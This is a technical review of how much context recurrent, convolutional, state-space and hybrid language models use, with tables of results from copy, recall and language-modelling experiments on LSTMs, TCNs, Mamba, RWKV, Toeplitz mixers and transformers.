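Real text contains a natural version of the copy task whenever a word reappears. Khandelwal and colleagues compared two ways of damaging the context on the Penn Treebank, deleting just the earlier occurrences of the target word or deleting everything beyond the last 50 words:

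| Where the target word had already occurred | Rise in perplexity without its earlier occurrences | Rise in perplexity without any distant context |
|---|---|---|
| Within the last 50 words | almost 9% | about 3.5% |
| Only further back | 2% | 12% |

The network apparently copied words that had occurred recently. It predicted words that had last occurred much earlier mostly from the general subject of the text, since the particular earlier occurrence hardly mattered.

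A neural cache, a form of external memory, could recover much of the information the LSTM lost. It stores the LSTM's state at each past word and raises the probability of words whose stored states resemble the current one. Khandelwal and colleagues used a cache of 500 words on the Penn Treebank and 3,875 on WikiText-2. For words that had occurred only in the distant context, removing the cache raised perplexity by 28% on the Penn Treebank and 53% on WikiText-2. The distant text therefore contained useful information that the LSTM did not use by itself, so the short history it uses is partly a limitation of the network and not only a property of language. However, the cache made predictions worse for words that had not occurred before.

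These results are compatible with the copy experiments, even though the LSTM in the 2018 comparison lost ten random symbols before the delay reached 50 steps and the language model used 200 words of context. Many words in a passage point to the same topic, and remembering it for just 20 words improves predictions, so each small increase in memory lowers the training loss. In the copy task, remembering the symbols for only part of the delay doesn't help. The network must also reproduce them in the exact order, whereas the language model made no use of word order beyond 50 words.

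Khandelwal's team did not train the network on shortened or scrambled contexts, so some of the damage comes from unfamiliar input, and they treat the increases in perplexity they measured as upper limits. They point to an earlier LSTM that other researchers trained with a context of only 13 words. Its perplexity was about 8% above that of the full-context network, whereas cutting their own network's context to 13 words at test time raised its perplexity by 25%.

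### Stable and unconstrained networks on four tasks

Miller and Hardt proved that a stable recurrent network behaves like one with a finite window, and they also tested whether stability hurts performance on real data. They tuned a one-layer plain recurrent network and a one-layer LSTM on four tasks: predicting the next notes in the JSB Chorales, labelling the words of airline queries (for example, marking "Boston" as the departure city), predicting words in WikiText-2, and predicting characters in the Penn Treebank. They then retrained the same networks, adjusting the weights after every update to keep the networks stable.

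| Task | Plain network, unconstrained | Plain network, stable | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chorales (loss) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Airline queries (F1 score, higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| WikiText-2 words (perplexity) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Penn Treebank characters (bits per character) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The constraint barely reduced the plain networks' performance, but it made the LSTMs clearly worse at language. This may be because the stability conditions for LSTMs are strict and hold the gates' recurrent weights close to zero. The comparison also slightly favours the unconstrained networks, because Miller and Hardt chose the training settings for them and did not retune for the constrained ones.

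They argue that the gap is illusory because the unconstrained LSTMs are stable on real text. The original stability condition has to hold for every possible input and every pair of states. Their weaker version covers only inputs from the data and states that gradient ascent can reach. By this measure, about 80 successive updates of the character-level LSTM, taken together, bring any two such states closer, and the word-level LSTM needs about 100.

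The figure of 80 steps marks the point at which contraction sets in. It is not a memory length, and it does not measure how strong the contraction is. If states came only 1% closer every 80 characters, a difference between them would take about 5,500 characters to halve. In the experiment, the LSTM trained under the constraint did not match the unconstrained one.

Two other measurements give more information about how much history the networks use. Miller and Hardt computed how strongly the loss at one step depends on an input some steps earlier, averaged over the training text. This gradient shrank with distance in both plain recurrent networks and LSTMs throughout training, but more slowly in the LSTMs. They also trained networks on sequences cut to $k$ steps. Increasing $k$ helped both kinds at first, but at large $k$ the LSTMs stopped improving and the plain networks became slightly worse,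 perhaps because training became unstable. Training with the full history was impractical, so their comparison of weights used 65 steps as a stand-in and cannot show what a network might learn from longer sequences.

Instability helped in one case, the chorales, where unconstrained networks trained on short sequences scored better than stable ones. Their largest expansion factor per step was about 3.5. With longer sequences, this factor fell to about 1.5 and the advantage disappeared. Exploding gradients do less harm on short sequences because they are multiplied over fewer steps.

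### Convolutional language models with short windows

If a language model gains little from distant words, a convolutional network with a modest window should be able to compete with an LSTM. *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (Dauphin, Fan and colleagues, 2016) showed that it can on WikiText-103, a collection of whole Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. An eight-layer convolutional network reached a perplexity of 44.9, against 48.7 for an LSTM with 1,024 units from an earlier paper. The convolutional network's filters have size 4 and no dilation, so by the usual calculation its window is 25 words. A larger network with 14 layers and a window of 47 words reached 37.2.

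Dauphin's team then varied the window and chose the best combination of depth and filter size for each length. Gains shrank sharply beyond 40 words, and 30 words were enough for strong results, even though the articles average about 4,000 words. Because the team trained a separate network for each window, their result avoids the mismatch in Khandelwal's experiment. But it shows only what convolutional networks of that size could extract from longer contexts, and the cache experiments suggest that more was available.

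Dauphin and colleagues' convolutional network also outperformed a comparable LSTM on the Google Billion Word dataset, with a perplexity of 38.1 against 39.8 (lower is better). The sentences in that dataset average 20 words and are shuffled, so a long memory could hardly have helped.

Bai and colleagues included similar comparisons in the paper that reported the copy results. The windows in this table follow from their published settings:

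| Data | TCN window | LSTM | TCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, words (perplexity) | 61 words | 78.93 | 88.68 |
| WikiText-103, words (perplexity) | 125 words | 48.4 | 45.19 |
| LAMBADA, last words (perplexity) | 187 words | 4,186 | 1,279 |
| Penn Treebank, characters (bits per character) | 29 characters | 1.36 | 1.31 |
| text8, characters (bits per character) | 63 characters | 1.50 | 1.45 |
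| JSB Chorales (loss) | 13 steps | 8.45 | 8.10 |
| Nottingham folk tunes (loss) | 151 steps | 3.29 | 3.07 |

The TCN outperformed the recurrent networks on every task except word-level prediction on the Penn Treebank. A longer memory cannot explain most of these wins, because a window of 29 characters covers only five or six English words, and 13 steps of a chorale is a short phrase. In these cases the TCN must have made better use of the recent past or trained more easily.

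LAMBADA is the only one of these tests designed to need a broad context, and Bai and colleagues offer it as evidence that the copy result carries over to real data. It consists of about 10,000 passages from novels, with 4.6 sentences of context on average. People can guess the last word after reading the whole passage, but not from the final sentence alone. The TCN's perplexity was less than a third of the LSTM's.

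Several things besides memory could account for this. Bai's team took the LSTM scores for LAMBADA and WikiText-103 from a paper by Grave and colleagues instead of training the LSTMs themselves, so the networks were not matched in size, training or tuning. Both networks also did badly, since a perplexity of 1,279 means the right word typically got a probability of less than one in a thousand. The required distance is only a few sentences, which fits within the 150 to 250 words that Khandelwal's LSTM used, so the LSTM probably had trouble retrieving a particular word rather than reaching back far enough. The best earlier result also suggests this, as a large LSTM with a neural cache, also by Grave's team, reached a perplexity of 138.

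The Penn Treebank result is just as hard to interpret as evidence for the LSTM. The dataset is small and networks overfit it easily, and Bai and colleagues attribute the LSTM's lead to a carefully optimised design with several kinds of dropout. Khandelwal's LSTM, trained differently, reached a perplexity of 56.89 on the same test text without a cache. The gap between the two LSTMs is more than twice the gap between Bai's LSTM and the TCN.

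A direct test would be to shorten the context given to each trained network, or to train it with several context lengths, and measure how much the score worsens. Without such a test, a lower perplexity shows that one network predicts better but not how much history it uses.

The scores are also old. *GHOST* (2026), a paper on shrinking the state of the recurrent language model Mamba-2, reports that the original model has 65.6% accuracy on LAMBADA. Perplexity and accuracy are different measures, but a network that typically gives the right word a probability of one in several thousand could not predict it correctly about two-thirds of the time.

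### Long memory as a property of the data

Greaves-Tunnell and Harchaoui (2019), in *A Statistical Investigation of Long Memory in Language and Music*, first tested whether the data themselves have long memory in the statistical sense, meaning that correlations fade as a power of the distance. They represented text as a series of word vectors, each with 200 numbers, and estimated $d$, which is above 0 if the series has long memory.

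The estimate comes from the slowest fluctuations in the series. A series with long memory has more and more power at lower frequencies $\omega$, in proportion to $\omega^{-2d}$, so the slope of the spectrum near zero gives $d$. Averaged over the components of the vectors, the results were:

| Data | Average $d$ |
|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.163 |
| Children's books | 0.064 |
| King James Bible | 0.192 |
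| Bach cello suite | 0.100 |
| Miles Davis, *Kind of Blue* | 0.322 |
| Songs by Oum Kalthoum | 0.343 |

All six are significantly above zero. The music figures are for features computed from recordings, so they do not apply directly to the written notes in the JSB Chorales.

For a text of $N$ words, the method uses only fluctuations that take at least about $\sqrt{N}$ words to repeat. In the Penn Treebank this is roughly 900 words, which is longer than a typical article. The collection's long memory must therefore come largely from similarities between articles, and an LSTM would lose little by forgetting each article at its end.

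Even if text has long memory, that memory may not help predict the next word. In a fractionally integrated series with $d = 0.163$, forecasting from only the last $L = 100$ values raises the variance of the forecast error by a fraction of about $d^2/L$, or 0.03%. Words are not such a series, but a network can evidently use only 200 words of history even when there is strong statistical evidence of long memory.

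Greaves-Tunnell and Harchaoui then trained three recurrent networks, including an LSTM, on the Penn Treebank and fed them artificial noise. If a network had learned to produce the long memory of its training text, it should turn noise without any memory into states with a $d$ near 0.163. Instead, all the estimates were within 0.003 of zero. They also fed in noise with the opposite of long memory, which a network that had learned the text's long memory would exactly cancel, bringing $d$ to zero. None of the three fully cancelled it, though the LSTM came close (its average $d$ was −0.008, with a p-value of 0.04).

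The noise tests confirm on trained networks what Zhao and colleagues proved about recurrent networks driven by noise. They don't show what happens when the input is text, because long-range dependence in the input can pass into the network's state. Khandelwal's network responded to words 200 places back.

### Mamba, RWKV and longer contexts

Mamba, introduced in 2023, is a state-space model, a type of recurrent network that updates its state mostly linearly and can process a whole training sequence in parallel. Developers train such models on far more text than LSTMs were trained on in 2018, and in sequences of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words).

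The scores for Mamba-2 in *GHOST* give a rough idea of how much context it uses. Average perplexity fell as the stretches of text used for the evaluation became longer. The averages include the opening words of each stretch, which the model has to predict with almost no context. If the first half of a stretch scores the same as a separate stretch of half the length, the perplexity $P'$ of the second half follows from the two averages:

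$$\ln P' = 2\ln P_{2L} - \ln P_L$$

| Length of stretch in tokens | Average perplexity | Implied perplexity in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 23.04 | 16.7 |
| 256 | 18.52 | 14.9 |
| 512 | 15.88 | 13.6 |
| 1,024 | 14.20 | 12.7 |
| 2,048 | 13.17 | 12.2 |

Mamba-2's perplexity is still about 4% lower in the last thousand tokens than in the 512 before them. By the 1% standard that gave 200 words for the LSTM, Mamba-2 uses at least several hundred tokens of history and probably more than a thousand. This estimate is based on published averages, which can't be used to tell whether the model keeps exact words or a general impression.

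The influence of single tokens still fades with distance, as theory predicts. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, proved that in one layer of a model like Mamba, a token's influence on a later output shrinks at least exponentially with distance because, as with a forget gate, each update multiplies the old state by numbers between 0 and 1. They also measured this influence in Mamba models of several sizes and found that its logarithm fell in a straight line with distance, both before and throughout training. This suggests that the fading comes from the design and the starting values as well as from the statistics of text. However, exponential decay can be slow, and the theorem doesn't specify the distance over which the influence fades.

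Models seem to need depth to use more context. Wang's team trained Mamba models with 16 to 72 layers on stretches of 2,048 or 8,192 tokens. Deeper models did better mainly with the longer stretches, and beyond a certain depth the results got worse. They caution that perplexity is a poor measure of long-range memory, because predicting text depends mostly on the recent past.

A transformer is a network that uses stored representations of earlier tokens. In *Forgetting Curve*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a version that carries some of these representations over from one stretch of text to the next. Its perplexity kept falling as the context grew far beyond 1,000 tokens, but its ability to repeat a passage it had read disappeared at about 1,000.

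The test is a copy task with real text. The model reads a passage from a book twice, and the score is how often it predicts the next token correctly in the second half of the second reading. For comparison, an unrelated passage replaces the first reading, which shows how many tokens the model would get right without having seen the passage. None of the models received special training for the test.

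| Model | Nominal context length | Longest passage copied with 99% accuracy | Longest passage where the first reading still helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba (2.8 billion weights) | 2,000 | none | 2,300 |
| RWKV (7 billion weights) | 4,000 | 265 | 3,600 |
| Llama 2 base (7 billion, transformer) | 4,000 | none | 2,700 |
| Mistral 0.2 base (7 billion, transformer) | 32,000 | 22,000 | over 30,000 |

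RWKV, like Mamba, is a recurrent language model that developers can train in parallel. Both kept some trace of a passage for thousands of tokens, far longer than the LSTM of 2018 kept particular words, but neither could repeat a long passage exactly. They did not do much worse than Llama 2, which has a similar nominal context length, so much of Mistral's lead may come from training on longer text. Beyond their training length, however, Mamba and RWKV, unlike the transformers, did worse after reading the passage than after reading unrelated text.

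Recurrent models can also predict less accurately when a text is longer than those they were trained on. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) measured perplexity at each position in long documents. An ideal model's perplexity would never rise, because more context can only help. In Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models of every size, perplexity rose once the text was longer than those used in training, in some cases by orders of magnitude. Mamba-3, a 2026 successor, did much better. Its perplexity was only 8% to 12% higher at positions 65,536 to 131,071 than at positions 1,024 to 2,047. *Mamba-3* (2026) reports the same contrast on a different collection of text, with models of 1.5 billion weights.

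Nearly constant perplexity over 131,000 tokens is a sign that the model is stable, but it does not measure how much of that history the model uses. A model that relied only on the last few hundred tokens would produce the same flat curve.

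## Copying longer content: state-space and long-convolution models

Mamba and other recurrent language models retain some information about a passage for thousands of tokens but often cannot repeat it exactly. Since 2024, researchers have mostly tested copying by giving a model a long random string and asking it to repeat the string immediately. This tests the state's capacity more than the standard copy task does, because a state of fixed size cannot hold an arbitrarily long string. But in the published experiments, models often failed on strings far shorter than their states could hold, and better starting values, learning rates or layer widths removed some of these failures.

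### How a linear recurrence updates its state

A state-space model replaces the tanh update of a plain recurrent network with a linear one. For a single state value,

$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + b\,x_t, \qquad y_t = c\,h_t$$

An input therefore contributes $c\,a^n b$ to the output $n$ steps later. The decay factor $a$ plays the same role as an LSTM's forget gate.

Because the update is linear, a computer can process many steps at once. One step multiplies the state by $a_1$ and adds a number $w_1$, and the next multiplies by $a_2$ and adds $w_2$. Together they multiply the state by $a_1 a_2$ and add $w_2 + a_2 w_1$, which has the same form as a single step. The computer can merge steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, so a sequence of 1,000 steps takes only about ten rounds. A tanh between the steps would prevent this merging.

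Mamba computes its update from the current token. Up to small differences between versions, each state value follows

$$h_t = e^{-\lambda \Delta_t}\, h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The positive number $\lambda$ is a learned constant, while the layer computes the step size $\Delta_t$ and the weights $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the token. Each channel has several state values, from 16 to 128 in most of the experiments below. In Mamba-2, all the channels in a group, called a head, share one decay factor.

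The step size $\Delta_t$ acts as a gate. With $\lambda = 1$, a step size of 0.001 keeps 99.9% of the state and writes the new token with a weight of 0.001, while a step size of 3 keeps 5% and writes with a weight of 3. The step size therefore controls both how much of the state is kept and how strongly the new token is written, much as a single gate does in a GRU.

Over a long delay, the decay factors multiply and shrink both the stored value and the learning signal, as forget gates do. Keeping half of a value for 4,000 steps requires an average factor of at least 0.99983. If the factors are this close to 1 at the start of training, the error at the end of a long string still reaches the steps where the symbols arrived.

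Slow decay also lets a layer look up earlier tokens. Written out in full, the weight of token $j$ in the output at step $i$ is

$$C_i^\top \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} a_k\Big) B_j$$

If all the factors $a_k$ are close to 1, the product drops out and leaves $C_i^\top B_j$, which depends on how well the two vectors match and not on how far apart the tokens are. The layer then behaves like a simple form of attention, the operation by which a transformer compares the current token with every earlier one. Unlike a transformer, it has to add all the earlier tokens together in a state of fixed size.

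### From a long wait to a long string

In the newer copy test, the model reads a random string and a separator, then repeats the string one symbol at a time, taking each symbol it produces as input. It must remember each symbol of an $L$-symbol string for $L$ steps, so a longer string increases both the delay and the amount to remember.

| Test | Content | Time each symbol must last |
|---|---|---|
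| Standard copy task with $T = 1000$ | 10 symbols of 8 kinds, 30 bits | 1,010 steps |
| 300 random letters | 300 symbols of 26 kinds, about 1,410 bits | 300 steps |
| 512 random tokens of 256 kinds | 512 symbols, 4,096 bits | 512 steps |

The last test has about half the delay of the first and 137 times as much content.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, began this line of work with a proof that such a test has a hard limit. Suppose that a recurrent model's state has $b$ bits and therefore at most $2^b$ possible values. Once the model has read the separator, everything it produces depends only on its state. The symbols it reads back add no information, because they too came from that state. The model can thus produce at most $2^b$ different answers. There are $D^L$ strings of $L$ symbols drawn from an alphabet of $D$, so the chance of reproducing a random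 one correctly is at most

$$\frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

To reproduce every string of 512 tokens, each with 256 possible values, the state needs 4,096 bits, the size of 128 numbers stored at 32 bits each. A state that is one bit too small can reproduce at most half of the strings, and one that is ten bits too small can reproduce at most one in 1,024.

This limit holds for any update rule and any number of parameters, so adding weights cannot overcome it. It applies to perfect reproduction of random strings. A 2,048-bit state could still store half of the 512 tokens exactly, and ordinary text takes far fewer bits to store than random symbols.

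Transformers avoid the limit by storing something for every token they read. Jelassi's team constructed a two-layer transformer that copies by finding the last $n$ symbols it wrote in the original string and outputting the symbol that follows them there. This method can fail only if some run of $n$ symbols occurs twice. For random strings, the probability of this is below $L^2 D^{-n}$, or about 0.8% for 300 letters and $n = 5$. The transformers they trained seem to use a similar method, since they copied less well when the strings contained repeated runs of five or more symbols.

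### The experiments in "Repeat After Me"

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and a Mamba model with about 160 million weights each, and an LSTM with about 40 million, the largest LSTM they managed to train. The models had to copy strings of up to 300 random letters, and an answer counted only if the whole string was right. This scoring is strict, because a model with 99% accuracy per letter would get only about 5% of 300-letter strings right.

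Mamba needed a hundred times as many training examples as the transformers. The LSTM did not learn the task, even when the researchers scored single letters. With strings of up to 30 letters, Mamba needed ten times as many examples as the transformers, and the LSTM learned the task with a hundred times as many.

The team then trained the models on strings of up to 50 symbols until every model copied them perfectly, and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The accuracy of the LSTM and Mamba fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length. A transformer with a modified way of encoding positions remained nearly perfect up to 1,000 symbols.

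A further experiment separated storing a string from searching through it. The models received a string and a short key taken from it, and had to output the symbols that followed the key. When the key came after the string, the models had to store the whole string, and the recurrent ones did poorly on strings longer than their training length of 30. When the key came first, the models only had to remember the key and find its match. The recurrent models then worked perfectly on longer strings and beat some of the transformers.

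Models trained on ordinary text showed the same gap. In a task that asked for one number from an invented phone book, the smallest transformer, with 410 million weights, did better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion, when the book had at least 70 entries. The Mamba models had lower perplexity on text, so better text prediction did not imply better recall.

However, the capacity limit cannot explain most of these results. The 160-million-weight Mamba had 24 layers with 1,024 channels and 32 state values per channel. Mamba layers usually double the number of channels internally, so its state held about 1.6 million numbers, while a string of 300 letters has only 1,410 bits. The LSTM's four layers held 8,192 numbers, also far more than needed. Jelassi's team acknowledged that a model with enough capacity might still not learn to use it.

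### Different starting values and learning rates

Later in 2024, Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues tested whether Mamba's trouble with copying came from training. In *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, they looked at which earlier tokens influenced each output in a Mamba model that had failed to copy 50 characters, and found that its layers used mostly recent tokens. They therefore initialized Mamba with $\lambda$ close to zero, so that almost nothing decayed, and with similar weights for computing $B$ and $C$, so that related tokens matched from the start.

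In Mamba-1, only the slower decay had a significant effect. In Mamba-2, each change helped, and using both helped more. A third change, making the short convolution inside each layer pass its input through unaltered at first, often brought accuracy to 100% when added to the other two.

With the default initialisation, a two-layer Mamba-2 tended to struggle to copy strings of 1,000 symbols. With the new initialisation, it learned to copy strings of about 4,000 symbols nearly perfectly. A model with the new initialisation and a state size of 32 also generalised to longer strings about as well as one with the default initialisation and a state size of 512. Enlarging the state increased the length to which copying generalised under the new initialisation, but hardly did so under the default. The capacity of the state therefore became the important limit only after the training problem was solved.

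This resembles the effect of chrono initialisation on LSTMs, but Trockman's method starts with almost no decay whatever the length of the string, and does not use the expected delay. Mamba models can also reach similar values by training on large amounts of text. Trockman and colleagues found layers in a pretrained Mamba with almost no decay and with matching $B$ and $C$ weights, and copying those layers into a new model made it easier to train on the copy task. Even so, Mamba could not copy strings much longer than the ones it had trained on.

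Results also depend on the learning rate. *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) reports more than 3,000 experiments on copying and on a recall task in which the model reads pairs of tokens and must give the partner of several of them. A transformer copied well over a wide range of learning rates, but Mamba did so only within a narrow one. On the recall task, Mamba's accuracy was near zero at most learning rates and nearly perfect at a few, so an earlier comparison that used a coarse grid of learning rates could have missed the good ones. With a finer grid, Mamba solved the recall task on sequences much longer than its width, although researchers had previously concluded that recurrent models needed a width about equal to the sequence length.

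### Width and depth at equal size

Okpekpe and Orvieto also changed the shape of the Mamba models in the copy test:

| Model | Layers | Width | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

At equal size, Mamba could copy as well as a transformer or hardly at all, depending on its depth and width. The Mamba in Jelassi's experiments had the same depth and width as the 24-layer version, which is the less favourable shape.

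Total state does not account for the difference. If both of the larger Mambas have the same number of state values per channel, the deep one has about 45% more state in total, but the wide one has 38% more per layer. State per layer may matter more than total state because the layer that does the lookup can only read its own state. Depth may also make training less stable. The table gives one score per model and omits the variation between runs, so a difference of a few points would mean little, but the gap between 16% and 100% is too large to dismiss easily.

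For transformers, the advice is instead to favor depth over width. On the recall task, a one-layer transformer got only about 2% right however wide it was, while a two-layer one solved the task even at a small width. A one-layer Mamba solved it when Okpekpe and Orvieto tuned the learning rate. Bai and colleagues matched the number of weights in their LSTMs and TCNs, but this does not determine how wide or deep each network should be.

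Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that decay causes the narrow range of learning rates. They compared Mamba with DeltaNet, a recurrent model whose update can change one direction of the state and leave the others unchanged. DeltaNet was about as insensitive to the learning rate as a transformer, while Mamba-2 was only slightly less sensitive than Mamba-1. These results support their explanation but don't prove it, because the models also differ in other ways.

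### What decay is good for

*On the Importance of Gating* (Tong, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) shows why removing decay altogether to try to make copying easier to learn can fail on long inputs. The paper analyses a simplified one-layer version of Mamba on a task in which the model reads a list of labelled items, then receives one of the items again and has to give its label. Each of $P$ items has a usual label, but in every example a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is reversed at random. A model that memorises the usual labels in its weights is right most of the time, but it must use the labels in the list to be right every time.

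Let $\alpha$ be the share of an item's trace that survives until the question. At the start of training, the model learns to look back faster than it memorises only if $\alpha$ is above roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - 2\varepsilon}{P}}$$

With 100 items and a tenth of the labels reversed, the threshold is about 0.09. A decay factor of 0.99 falls to that level after about 240 steps. Below the threshold, the model memorises first and learns the better solution only after a time proportional to $1/(\alpha \ln(1/\alpha))$, which is more than 3,000 times longer for $\alpha = 10^{-6}$ than for $\alpha = 0.01$. A fixed label allows a shortcut that random strings do not, but fast decay makes the useful signal hard to detect in both cases.

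On long lists, a lack of decay causes a different problem. Every item leaves a trace in the state, and the traces of the irrelevant ones interfere with the one the model needs. Without decay, the model's error rate on a list of $\ell$ items is about

$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell - 1}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors that represent the items and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d = 1{,}000$, the error is below 0.1% for 100 irrelevant items, 16% for 1,000 and 38% for 10,000, where guessing would give 50%. Some decay removes old interference, but the model can then find only items that are fairly close to the question. If the state fades over about $\tau$ steps, the greatest distance is proportional to $\tau \ln(d/\tau)$.

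Tong's team also changed the decay of pretrained Mamba models before fine-tuning them to call software tools described in their input. Changing the decay could raise or lower how often the models hallucinated, and slowing it improved the results in some cases.

### When the question comes first

A model that is told which name to look up before it reads a phone book has little to store. One ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, roughly as many as the standard copy task requires. Yet large Mamba models still do badly in this setting. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, studied this failure in two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

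The phone book test had two versions. In one, the correct entry looked like all the others, while in the other the word "target" appeared just before it. Adding this marker more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books. The state had the same capacity in both versions, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the failure without the marker.

Yarden's team then examined the step size $\Delta_t$, which determines how strongly Mamba writes a token to its state. They took the step sizes for the ten digits of the right number from a run on the marked version and used them in a run on the unmarked version. Accuracy rose nearly to the level of the marked version. The reverse swap lowered accuracy on the marked version to the level of the unmarked one. Multiplying the step sizes for those ten digits by a constant could bring accuracy close to 100% or close to zero, depending on the constant.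 The model could therefore hold and read the number if it wrote the digits strongly enough.

It often failed to do so because each layer computes its step size from the token's representation at that layer. At first, a digit's representation does not show that the digit belongs to the requested person, because the model needs several layers to combine it with the name and the question. The team trained simple classifiers on each layer and found that this information became clear within one or two layers in the marked version, but only after nearly ten in the unmarked one. It reached the step sizes several layers later still. Most of the layers whose step sizes mattered for the answer were in the early and middle parts of the network, so many of them had already written the right entry too weakly by the time the model identified it.

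This appears to conflict with Jelassi's experiment, where recurrent models did perfectly when the key came first. But Jelassi's team trained their models specifically on that task, whereas these were general language models. Yarden and colleagues attribute the late signal to both Mamba's design and its training.

### Long convolutions: Hyena and Toeplitz mixers

Convolutional networks can also copy long strings. A TCN reaches far back by stacking dilated filters. Other models make each filter as long as the sequence, so a single layer can cover all earlier tokens. Hyena does this with a small network that generates the filter, so the number of learned weights need not grow with the sequence length. It also multiplies the filter by a curve that gives more weight to recent tokens.

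In *Toeplitz MLP Mixers are Low Complexity, Information-Rich Sequence Models*, Badger and Roland (2026) train the weights of the long filter directly and arrange them in a Toeplitz matrix. This matrix has the same value along each diagonal, so the influence of one token on another depends only on the distance between them. With a fast Fourier transform, processing $n$ tokens takes time proportional to $n \log n$, compared with $n^2$ for ordinary attention.

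Badger and Roland tested copying on 512-token passages of web text, each repeated without a separator. Mamba-2 learned slowly, Hyena needed substantially fewer examples, and the Toeplitz mixers learned about as fast as transformers or faster. A Toeplitz mixer performed nearly as well as a Hyena model 32 times as wide. When they froze the Toeplitz weights at their random starting values, a simple version could not copy accurately even by the end of training, so the mixers must learn these weights.

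The test suits these networks particularly well because the next token in the second copy is always the one from 511 steps back. A filter with a single large weight at that distance would solve the task. The standard copy task with a fixed delay allows the same shortcut, but such a filter would fail in Jelassi's test, where the strings varied in length. Mamba's poor result may also be partly due to its settings, since Badger and Roland list a single peak learning rate for it, and a search like Okpekpe and Orvieto's might have found a better one.

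To generate text, a Toeplitz mixer also has to store its activations for every token it has read, so the counting argument puts no fixed limit on how much it can recall. Each new token takes about as much time and memory as in a transformer.

The mixers' advantage in copying did not extend to every task. On questions about a passage, they gave exact answers only 2.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for Hyena. On LAMBADA, they got 4.0% of the last words right, compared with 7.2% for Hyena and 23.6% for the transformer. When trained on ordinary text, the Toeplitz filters gave most of their weight to recent tokens, but this preference disappeared when the researchers trained them to reconstruct their input. The models had at most about 300 million parameters, so it is uncertain whether the advantage in copying would persist at the size of current language models.

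### Holding some things and replacing others

Copying rewards a model for keeping everything, but many practical tasks also require it to replace old information, for example when a user changes an instruction. *Naju* tests both abilities in the same models. In the retention test, the model reads several facts separated by padding and must recall one of them. In the overwriting test, an item's value changes several times and the model must recall the latest one. The models were trained on sequences of 512 steps and tested on sequences of 2,048.

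| Model | Retention accuracy | Overwriting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Naju | 99% | 89% |
| xLSTM (a recent extension of the LSTM) | 100% | 73% |
| GLA (gated linear attention) | 7% | 88% |
| Mamba | 62% | 77% |
| Mamba-2 | 33% | 68% |

Naju has separate gates for keeping and writing, as an LSTM does, but its state update is linear:

$$h_t = f_t \odot h_{t-1} + i_t \odot (B_t x_t)$$

A GRU uses one gate for both keeping and writing, so a GRU that keeps 99% of its state can write at most 1% of a new value. Mamba links the two less tightly because a larger $B_t$ can make up for a small step size, but the model has to learn this in training.

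Naju starts with its keep gate near 0.993 and its write gate near 0.12. If the keep gate stayed at its starting value, only about a millionth of a stored fact would remain after 2,048 steps. Since Naju recalled the facts almost perfectly at this length, it must have learned to hold its keep gate much closer to 1 during the padding.

State size does not explain the scores. Mamba-2 had as many state values per layer as Naju but recalled only a third of the facts. Larger states did not reliably help Mamba, whose average retention ranged from 47% to 73% across six combinations of width and state size. Results varied widely between runs, and the worst run of some Mamba settings scored 7%.

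The transformers scored only 12% on retention and 7% on overwriting in this suite. They nearly memorised the training examples but answered new ones of the same length almost at chance. Transformers easily solved a closely related recall task in Okpekpe and Orvieto's experiments, so the training set here was probably too small for them to learn the general rule. The scores are therefore better for comparing recurrent models with one another than with transformers.

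### Adding attention layers

Because transformers recall text much more reliably than state-space models, designers of language models often combine the two. Jelassi and colleagues recommended such hybrids in 2024. In Trockman's experiments, replacing the fourth of eight Mamba layers with a single attention head let the model copy strings of 50 symbols perfectly, and strings of 100 after training on strings of 50. The attention head learned to attend directly to the symbol it had to repeat, probably using position information from the Mamba layers below it.

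Larger hybrids also combine recurrence with attention, in different proportions. Griffin combines a gated linear recurrence with attention over recent tokens, while Jamba alternates attention layers with Mamba layers. Tong's team notes that recent hybrids, including Qwen's 2026 model, still depend on their attention layers for retrieval.

These layers seem to matter most when a question could be about any of many details in a text. In *LATIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) tested pretrained Mamba-2 models on passages with hidden numbers. The models consistently found a single number among irrelevant text, but their recall dropped considerably as the passages grew longer and contained more numbers.

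A hybrid model whose attention covers only a window of recent tokens still has a fixed amount of memory, so the counting argument applies to its recurrent state and stored tokens together. Strings longer than the window have to pass through the recurrent state. A hybrid whose attention covers the full text has no fixed limit, because its memory grows with every token. If one layer in eight uses full attention, the model stores about an eighth as much per token as a transformer of the same width and depth.
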